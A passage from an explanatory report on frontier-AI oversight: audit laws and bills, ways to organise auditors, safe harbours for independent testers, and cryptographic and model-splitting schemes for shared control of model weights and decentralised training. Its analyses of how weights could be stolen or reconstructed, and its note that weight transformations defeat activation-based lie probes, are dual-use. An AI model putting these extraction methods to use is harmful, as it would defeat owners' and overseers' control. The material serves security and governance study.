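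AAL-4 is meant to deal with that possibility. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers would inspect data centres without warning and take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering. They would also offer rewards to employees who reported a theft. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even then, the teams might miss a theft that used a method nobody had thought of.

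### Who has to accept an audit

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. The voluntary Code of Practice adds that outside evaluators should normally take part and have "appropriate" access, which it doesn't define. It also lets a company go without an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

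The Act itself gives the EU's AI Office the stronger power to evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 the office has also been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows for a single violation.

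Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires audits. Illinois became the first state to require them when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. The act covers frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. They will need an independent audit every year, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, as the start date.

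The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Much of the law concerns the safety framework the company writes for itself, so a company that promises little may pass easily. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) nonetheless describes the audit as a significant change, because other state laws rely mainly on what developers report about themselves.

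Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals for frontier AI that were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

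The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors took from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The July version set out uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

It also imposed different duties depending on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI endorsed the bill's independent audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and neither her version nor the other two proposals would override stronger state laws.

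Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

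| Rule | Applies to | Auditor and access | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | Outside evaluators with "appropriate" access; the AI Office can demand more | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | No compulsory audit | Penalties for breaking duties to publish and report | Enacted |
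| Illinois law | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent firm each year, under access rules in the law | Action by the attorney general or emergency management agency; no private lawsuits | Audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a model | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Bill |
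| SAFE AI Act | Use of a frontier model inside or outside the company | Government evaluators inside the company | The government could block a model; liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits.

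For now, American developers have made only voluntary promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The agreement sets no deadline for completing the audits.

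In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to require audits against standards that the government sets. The American Enterprise Institute argues that compulsory transparency should come first, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a law could require an audit and leave the choice of tests to a body that updates them.

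### Three ways to organise auditors

Brundage and colleagues want such a body to resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Private firms still audit American companies' accounts, but the PCAOB inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. The AI body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers and specialities, so a firm might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biological risks.

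AI safety has few of the detailed rules that let an inspector judge an audit in accounting, and Cotra doubts that the science is ready for them. Inspectors can also be compromised. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty because its staff had used stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of those involved had recently moved from the PCAOB to KPMG. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, which would make similar misconduct harder.

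In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers with industry funding and government supervision. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body would test leading models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. The news report *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) adds that the body would include independent experts and representatives of the open-source community. It would work with national laboratories on tests related to national security.

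Several analysts quoted in that report doubt that an industry body would serve the public. One argues that companies must put shareholders first, and another says members' views tend to dominate the groups that write standards. The second would still accept imperfect standards on some technical matters if they came quickly. A supporter of such a body points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators have reviewed one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

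The nuclear comparison is encouraging because a serious accident at one AI company could also damage the others. But nuclear operators often serve different regions and lose little by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Anthropic has already withheld evidence from the public partly because it could help rivals. Nuclear operators also have a government regulator that can shut a plant down, so the industry's own reviews are not the only safeguard.

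Government examiners, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on AI companies for contracts and could have a legal right of entry, but they do depend on politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, described the US government's testing centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

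The request is not evidence that anyone changed a test result. But the White House also negotiates with AI companies and has an interest in how well the American industry does. If testers report to it informally, outsiders may not know who saw a finding first or asked for changes. An administration could play down a risk in a favoured company's model, or exaggerate one to delay a company it dislikes. Fixed terms for senior testers and a duty to publish their main findings would make both harder.

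All three proposals in Congress would leave decisions about dangerous models to the government, even though two of them rely on private organisations for testing. If those organisations can publish their conclusions, the public can at least see when an official overrules them.

### Who pays, and who can do the work

Anthropic has proposed a compromise on payment in a confidential draft bill that it showed to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's account (*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a catastrophe listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

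This rule would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator might still fear losing next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to have several sources of income, so that they can afford to lose a client. At AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay the auditors. For example, a regulator could charge developers a fee and choose the auditors itself, which would also stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

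Audit fees would be small relative to company revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above the Illinois threshold 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue, and the largest developers a far smaller share. Finding qualified auditors is harder. They need to understand AI training, computer security and corporate decision-making, and people with those skills can usually earn more at an AI company.

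Stricter independence rules make the shortage worse. Cooling-off periods exclude recent employees of AI companies, who often know best where to look. Some companies have proposed barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time, which would require a separate team for each developer. The White House deadline gives six companies four weeks from the announcement to hire auditors, and some may turn to the same few organisations. The EU Code's exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could become a common excuse.

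Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract specialists, so that no organisation needs every skill. They also expect automation to reduce costs, but the investigation at OpenAI showed that an AI assistant can make errors its users don't notice for some time. Accreditation could help new firms win clients, or it could protect existing firms from competition if the requirements were too expensive for new ones to meet.

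### Testing without permission

Independent researchers also find flaws in AI models. They often try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, which usually breaks the company's terms of use, so the company can close their accounts. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under that law. Its policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether testing for racial bias or bad medical advice counts as security research.

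A safe harbour would protect researchers from such consequences if they followed agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for good-faith research and auditing, provided that those protected follow established best practice. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code already promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data.

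The protection needs limits. Someone trying to copy a closed model might claim to be a researcher and send it many of the same questions a researcher would. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving a gap in liability. If an accredited auditor carelessly approved a dangerous model and the safe harbour covered the mistake, the victims might be unable to claim damages from the auditor. A narrower rule could protect testing and publishing while leaving auditors liable for assurances they were paid to give.

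## Dividing control of one model among several holders

A company that admits auditors still controls its model alone. Sharing that control takes more than a contract. Suppose three universities pay for a model together and agree that any use of it needs two votes out of three. If each keeps a copy of the weights, each can run the model, retrain it or pass it on without asking, and the other two may never find out. If they do find out, the contract only lets them sue afterwards. A shareholders' vote can't stop someone who has the file either. If only one university keeps a copy, the other two depend on it completely.

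Joint ownership gives joint control only if no owner can run the model alone. Researchers call technical arrangements that prevent this "shared model governance". Every such arrangement has a weakness if the model already exists, because whoever trained it has had all the weights and can't prove that no copy remains.

### Splitting the key

The method that uses the fewest resources is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the owners. Anyone can store the encrypted file, because it is useless without the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, even if the model takes up 1,000 GB, so dividing the key takes very little computation or storage.

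The owners could simply cut the key into three parts, but if one of them lost a part, nobody could use the model again. Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets them choose how many holders it takes to recover the key. For any two of three, the secret becomes the starting point of a straight line. Take the secret 5 and a randomly chosen slope of 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 17:

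P(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

The three holders get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is its value at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the secret. For example, the first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

A holder with only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could start at any of the 17 possible secrets with equal probability. Real systems use a far larger number than 17 and can require more holders by replacing the line with a curve. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that if the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree t, any t + 1 shares recover it.

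Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects the model only until they combine their shares. To run the model in the ordinary way, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and whoever operates that computer can copy them. If two universities combine their shares to answer one batch of questions, a technician who copies the decrypted weights can later run the model without anyone's permission.

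In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, a white paper for the Atoma network, Lee, António and Khan (2024) propose releasing keys only to attested hardware that hides the weights from its operator. This requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

### Splitting the model itself

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each owner a different part of the weights. In its example, Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. To train the model, Alice runs her layer on the data and sends the activations to Bob. Bob completes the calculation, compares the output with the right answer, and sends back the gradients Alice needs to update her layer. Either owner can stop training, or any later use of the model, by not running their part.

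The protection depends on how much it would cost Bob to rebuild Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones. They measured the difficulty as a ratio:

H(α) = C′(α) / C(α)

Here α is a share of the progress the model made in training, so α = 1 means full performance. C(α) is the average number of steps the original training took to reach that share, and C′(α) is the number the attacker needs with the fastest retraining method. A ratio of 0 would mean no protection, and a ratio of 1 would mean that retraining takes the attacker as many steps as training from scratch.

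To estimate the ratio, they trained two image classifiers and several game-playing agents, replaced the weights in one layer or block of each model with random numbers, and retrained it. Restoring a classifier's full performance took about 40 per cent as much training as the original run, and partial recovery often took much less. The number of missing weights made little difference, even though some layers had hundreds of times as many as others. An owner therefore can't judge how hard its part would be to replace by the part's size.

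The game-playing agents were harder to restore because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and has to explore the game again to collect useful experience. Restoring them was much easier when the attacker had the original agent's saved experience.

If these results held for a language model that cost $300 million to train, rebuilding the missing part would cost about $120 million. That would deter most thieves, but perhaps not a wealthy co-owner that wanted to get rid of its partners. An owner that could accept slightly worse performance might pay far less. The classifier that was cheaper to restore to partial performance had skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. Modern language models have them too, so they may also be cheaper to restore partially, but the experiments did not test this.

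The 40 per cent is also only the lowest figure the researchers found, and they think much faster methods probably exist. Bob could save the activations that Alice sends him and train a replacement layer to produce the same ones. These would guide the training much more directly than the model's final answers. Martic and colleagues say that access to past activations still needs investigation.

### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

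Secure multi-party computation offers stronger protection by splitting every number in the model into shares. If the holders use remainders after division by 17, as before, a weight of 3 might be split into 9 and 11, because 9 + 11 = 20, which leaves 3. Each share looks random. To double the weight, both holders double their shares and keep the remainders, 1 and 5, which add up to 6. To add two secret numbers, each holder adds its own shares of them.

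Multiplying two secret numbers x and y takes more work. The holders need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. They reveal x − a and y − b, which disclose nothing about x and y because a and b are random, and then use

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

If x = 3, y = 4, a = 1 and b = 6, then c = 6 and the revealed differences are 2 and −2. The formula gives 6 + 12 − 2 − 4 = 12, which is xy. Each holder can work out its share of the result because it only has to multiply its shares by numbers that both holders know. The random numbers can be used for only one multiplication, because reusing them could let the holders learn how different secrets are related.

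*Comet* (2025) describes how this works for a whole model. The owner splits the weights into shares and gives them to at least two servers, which run the model layer by layer. Intermediate results also stay split into shares. No server can read the weights, and the computation cannot continue unless every server takes part.

The servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) explain in *Beyond Latency* that multiplication and functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, make communication the main bottleneck. They assume a round trip takes 0.02 milliseconds on a local network and 70 milliseconds over a long distance. Putting the servers in one building would speed up communication, but it would also make it harder to guarantee that they don't collude, especially if one company runs them all. One variant of the method does much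 of the work in advance, but it needs gigabytes of key material that the servers can't reuse.

With homomorphic encryption, a single host can do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers, and the result is correct once someone decrypts it. The host can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate other functions. Each operation also adds a little noise, which the host has to clear with a procedure that takes a lot of computation before the noise builds up and ruins the result.

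The owners could encrypt the weights this way and split the decryption key among themselves, so that the host would need their help with every answer. They would have to decrypt each answer jointly without ever assembling the key, because the same key also decrypts the weights.

### Thousands of times slower

In 2018, Martic and colleagues ruled out homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation for training large neural networks. They put the computational overhead of each multiplication at more than 1,000 times for homomorphic encryption and more than 24 times for multi-party computation, before counting communication. Researchers have since run much larger models with these methods, but they are still slow.

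*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) kept both the weights and the user's prompt secret while running LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Producing one token took about five minutes, so a reply of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours. *EncFormer* (2026), which combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation, was faster than earlier systems of its kind but still roughly 30,000 times slower than running the model normally. At that rate, a run of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, takes more than two minutes instead of 4.5 milliseconds.

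Adding more holders slows the model further. In one test in *Federated Inference* (2026), a very small model took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 158 with four, not counting communication delay.

Some recent systems are much faster, but they protect the user's prompt rather than the weights, which the host can read and copy. Themis, an open-source system (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ran an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens through a Llama model with 8 billion weights in 366 seconds on one H100 processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. An H100 normally processes an unencrypted prompt of this length in about a hundredth of a second, so even these systems are thousands of times slower.

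Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, cut the running time of an earlier two-server system by up to a third, but they too treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise. That assumption suits a hospital that wants to hide patient records from a cloud company, but not co-owners who want to keep one another from running the model alone. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats encrypted prompts and encrypted weights as separate settings, and says the choice between them depends on whether the model's owner is willing to share the model with the host.

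Encrypting the weights would probably lengthen these times considerably. Fan and colleagues' system mostly multiplies encrypted activations by unencrypted weights. If the weights were encrypted too, nearly every multiplication would involve two encrypted numbers, which takes more computation, and the weights would need far more memory.

*From Models to Services* (2026) finds that cryptographic methods give the strongest guarantees of those it surveys, but that most tests use models no larger than BERT. Many of these methods, including Dong and colleagues' three-party system, protect against parties who try to learn more than they should, but only if those parties follow the protocol. Co-owners in a serious dispute might not, and protecting against those who send false numbers takes more computation and communication.

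### Pieces that stop fitting together

Model splitting is much faster, but a holder who keeps rejoining under new names could collect every part. Long and colleagues address this problem with Unextractable Protocol Models, a method that transforms the parts over time.

Suppose a model has two blocks, each with a single weight and its own holder. The first block multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4, so the model multiplies by 12. The first holder then doubles its weight and the second halves its own, which gives 6 and 2. Later the first holder multiplies its weight by 2.5 and the second divides its own by 2.5, which gives 15 and 0.8. The model still multiplies by 12 after each change, but a thief who copied the 6 before the second change and the 0.8 after it has a model that multiplies by 4.8.

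The thief could repair this model by learning the factor of 2.5. The two holders know it when they make the change and are supposed to delete it afterwards. A thief who took part in that change would know it too, so newcomers receive a block only after two more changes, when they will be missing at least one factor.

In a real model, blocks exchange thousands of numbers for each token, so the factor is a random matrix T. If V is the last table of weights in one block and U the first in the next, the holders replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The product stays the same, because

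(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

Rounding errors could still build up over many changes, so Long and colleagues prefer matrices that rotate the numbers without stretching them, and they keep a more precise copy of each block on disk. After 10,000 changes, their test models (versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights or fewer) performed almost exactly as before.

A change every 30 seconds is estimated to add about 3 per cent to the Llama model's running time, 0.1 per cent to its communication and 10 per cent to its memory use. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the time. This is far less overhead than cryptographic methods add, but the protection is weaker.

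Long and colleagues tested how weak by combining blocks from different times and trying to repair the model with further training. Before the repair, the model was about as bad as an untrained one. Reaching a chosen standard took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch, and a stricter standard took about 80 per cent. For a $300 million model, 60 per cent would be $180 million. As with Martic and colleagues' figure, a better attack could lower these percentages, and nobody has shown that they hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

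An attack that needs far fewer resources is already possible in principle. If the same input passes through the model before and after a change, someone who sees both sets of activations can calculate the missing matrix by solving linear equations. Long and colleagues consider this impractical, because the system sends data to machines at random and can check for suspicious activations. In a public service, however, an attacker could also be a customer and send the same prompts repeatedly, so the operators would have to guard against that.

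### When a crowd colludes

The method also relies on no group controlling many of the machines. Let p be the share of machines that an attacker controls, R the number of copies of each block, S the number of blocks and T the number of time steps. If the system keeps assigning blocks at random, Long and colleagues estimate the chance of collecting a complete set that fits together as

(T − 2)(3pR)ˢ

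as long as 3pR is well below 1. The attacker needs every block within three consecutive steps, which explains the factor of 3. With 1 per cent of the machines, five copies of each of ten blocks and a million steps, the chance is below 1 per cent. With 10 per cent of the machines, the approximation no longer works, but the full formula gives a chance of about 10 per cent in any three consecutive steps. Over a million steps, the attacker would almost certainly succeed. Keeping each machine on the same block, as Long and colleagues also suggest, would make this harder.

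The changes add little protection when the owners are a small, known group. If three universities hold one block each and two of them collude, those two already have blocks that fit together, and the only obstacle is rebuilding the third.

These changes also make auditing harder. Each one alters the activations that pass between blocks, so a probe trained to detect lying from those activations would stop working. A commitment to the old weights would no longer match the new ones, even though the model behaves the same. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting the weights. They suggest that a range of participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish regular measurements.

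### Copies that need permission to run

A different approach gives users the whole model in a form that works only with the owner's permission. *OML* (Cheng, 2025), which began as a white paper for the start-up Sentient, describes such a format. The user runs the model on their own machine but needs a new permission code for each input. Several owners could control the codes together, because issuing one takes far less computation than running the model.

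If the permission check is just an extra step in the program, the user can delete it. Cheng describes several ways to make that harder. Developers can scramble the program and build the check into the model's calculations, but a skilled attacker with enough time may still remove it. Secure hardware can hide the weights if the user has the right equipment. With homomorphic encryption, the user can receive an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt, but Cheng estimates that this is around 1,000 times slower.

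Cheng shows that a user with unlimited authorised queries can reconstruct what the model does. Even a perfect authorisation check would not prevent this, so the owner also has to limit how many permissions it sells.

Detecting misuse takes fewer resources than preventing it. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, which serve as fingerprints, and can then ask a suspicious online service those questions to check whether it runs the model. Cheng reports 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, with no measurable loss of performance. Co-owners could put different fingerprints in each copy to find out who leaked one. But several of them could merge their copies to weaken the fingerprints, and an owner that used its copy only in private would probably never be caught. Even if the other owners detected misuse, they couldn't use the fingerprints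 to take the copy back.

### How many holders must agree

Owners who use secret sharing have to decide how many holders it takes to unlock the model. With five owners, the choices look like this:

| Shares needed | Owners who could secretly unlock it together | Refusals that block it | Shares they can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (everyone has a copy) | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
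| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A higher threshold makes collusion harder but makes deadlock and accidental loss more likely. If each owner has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share in a given year, independently of the others, a group that needs all five shares has a 23 per cent chance of losing the model that year, compared with about 0.1 per cent for a group that needs any three of the five. A threshold of half or less could let two rival groups each unlock the model and run different versions. A simple majority is usually the most sensible starting point.

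The holders can replace their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, they could add the line 2x, which is 0 at x = 0, to turn 8, 11 and 14 into 10, 15 and 3. An old share can't be combined with a new one to recover the secret, so a stolen share becomes useless unless the thief gets another from the old set. Replacing shares can also shut out a former owner, but only if enough of the others delete their old ones.

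Collusion is hard to detect, because two holders can combine their shares in private without leaving a trace in the official system. Owners can reduce the risk by choosing holders with different interests, such as a company, a public agency and a users' association. But such holders are also more likely to disagree about how to run the model, so the owners need a rule for deadlocks. For instance, the last approved version might keep running while the holders negotiate, unless someone reports a serious danger.

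Different thresholds for different decisions are also difficult to enforce. The universities might want two votes to run the model but all three to retrain it or release it to the public. But if two shares unlock the weights, two holders can also retrain or release the model. The lowest threshold then applies to every use of the weights, even if the contract sets higher ones. Attested hardware could restrict what a program does with the weights, as long as the weights never leave the hardware.

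With split models and multi-party computation, holders have to take part in every calculation, which gives them more control. But a model may produce thousands of tokens a minute, too many for the holders to vote on each one. In practice, they would vote on rules, and their computers would apply them automatically. A holder whose software approves every request formally has a veto but may not notice when to use it.

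### Stopping the model in an emergency

A dangerous fault may leave no time for the holders to vote. If a model can run only when all its holders take part, any one of them can stop it by switching off a machine. This gives strong protection when the danger is real, but it also lets one holder make demands of the others by threatening to stop the model. A sudden stop could itself cause harm if, for example, a hospital relied on the model.

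Splitting the key gives much less control in an emergency, because once a machine has decrypted the weights, refusing to provide a share has no effect until the machine restarts. The owners could use hardware that deletes the weights every day unless enough holders renew their permission. They could also let any one holder stop the model but require three of five to restart it, with a penalty for false alarms. None of these measures would stop someone from running a copy they had already taken.

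A model that runs on many strangers' machines is the hardest to stop. Long and colleagues' design keeps several copies of each block so that the model survives when people leave. With five copies, stopping the model by leaving would require all five holders of the same block to leave before waiting machines could replace them. The system also assigns blocks without revealing which is which, so objectors would not know whom to persuade. An emergency stop would therefore have to be part of the software that coordinates the machines, and anyone with sole control of that software could shut down the model without the other owners' consent.

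## Training a model on many contributors' computers

Co-owners who divide a finished model have to trust that whoever trained it didn't keep a copy. They can avoid this if they train the model together and nobody ever holds all of it. Joint training also gives contributors grounds to claim a share, because computing power makes up a large part of the cost of a leading model. But they become owners only if the project's rules or a contract give them that right. A cloud company, for example, also supplies computing power and gets a fee for it, with no share of the model.

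A model trained in many places can still have one owner. OpenAI and Google have trained models across several data centres, which helps companies that can't get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "distributed" training because one company still directs it. They use "decentralised" for training on computers that a community supplies, without a central coordinator. No training run was fully decentralised by that definition when they wrote, and the larger runs since then have also had coordinators.

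### The communication problem

In the usual method, each participant trains a copy of the model on different text. After every step, the participants average their corrections to the weights, so that all the copies stay identical. Suppose the model has N weights, each correction takes up b bytes, the link carries B bytes per second, and the participants average once every H steps. Communication then takes

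t = Nb / (BH)

seconds per step. With 100 billion weights and two bytes for each correction, a participant has to send 200 GB. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 0.125 GB per second, so averaging after every step takes 1,600 seconds each time, or almost 27 minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs about 235,000 steps. At 1,600 seconds each, the participants would spend nearly twelve years on communication alone.

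If they shrink each correction to one byte and average only once every 500 steps, they send 100 GB in 800 seconds, or 1.6 seconds per step. Communication for the same run would then take a little over four days. It takes longer in real runs because the usual way of averaging sends about twice as much data over each link, as Avraham and colleagues point out. Home connections are also slower, with typical upload speeds of about 60 megabits per second.

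### Many steps alone, then an average

The saving comes mainly from DiLoCo, a method published in 2023. Each participant trains alone for many steps and then calculates how much each weight has changed. Suppose a weight starts at 5.0, and after 500 steps one participant has 5.4 and another has 5.2. The average change is 0.3, so in the simplest version both continue from 5.3.

The result differs from that of ordinary training because the copies drift apart between averages. In the DiLoCo experiments, quality fell only slightly when each copy trained alone for up to 500 steps, but the loss grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing power of a single data centre to get the same result.

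Participants can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections. Each correction sent took 14 bits, 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would have taken 146 times as much data. Participants kept most of what they didn't send and added it to the next round, so small corrections could build up instead of being lost. They spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of training.

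The drawback is that every participant needs enough memory to train the whole model. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Macrocosmos, which is developing a rival method, says these cost about $50 an hour to rent and argues that almost nobody can join on those terms.

Its own method splits the model into blocks, as Pluralis' does, so a contributor needs only one processor, which can cost as little as $1.25 an hour. But the machines must pass activations to one another throughout each step. Macrocosmos compressed each package of activations from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. Communication also takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the activations that cross each boundary but quadruples the computation in each block. Pluralis' run reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of training on data-centre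 processors.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block of the model its own training goal, so that contributors don't have to exchange activations during training. In a small simulation, quality barely fell when 86 per cent of the updates arrived on time, but fell sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent did.

### The largest runs so far

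A common rule of thumb puts the computing power for training at six operations per weight per token. The table uses it to compare the main runs:

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Contributors | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites at once | Prime Intellect |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants | Nous Research |
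| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 per round | Covenant AI |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines | Pluralis |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 processors in five US data centres | Macrocosmos |

Covenant-72B seems to be the largest completed run. Orion-100B is a bigger model, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days because of the cost and describes the run as a test of the system. At its speed of about 9,000 tokens per second, processing as much text as Covenant-72B did would take almost four years. Macrocosmos also hadn't yet opened the run to outsiders. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration on four machines with an even larger model, which has 176 billion weights.

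Covenant-72B is also much better than its predecessors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 67 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 per cent, and Consilience scored 24 per cent, about the score expected from guessing. Meta's Llama 2, a 2023 model of similar size, scored 66 per cent after training on almost twice as much text, and did slightly better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it looks old-fashioned now.

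Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning for its next model, INTELLECT-2. This suits scattered machines better because most of the work is generating answers, which a machine can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines helped further train an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though they don't know whether the decentralised method caused this. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

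In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used a similar amount. The computing power used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years.

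Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030. It thinks the internet is fast enough for much larger runs, but that the projects will struggle to gather the hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is forty times as many as Covenant-72B used but much less than Grok 4 used.

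### Checking strangers' work

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, so the organisers had to expect faulty and dishonest contributions. Macrocosmos learned this in June 2025, when its first open run collapsed almost immediately under a combination of overload and attacks. Proofs that a participant really did the training are still impractical at this scale. Covenant AI therefore tested the results, using a system called Gauntlet:

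1. Each participant trains on text that the system assigns to it and uploads its corrections.
2. A checking program, the validator, runs quick tests on every submission, for example to see whether the participant has the current version of the model.
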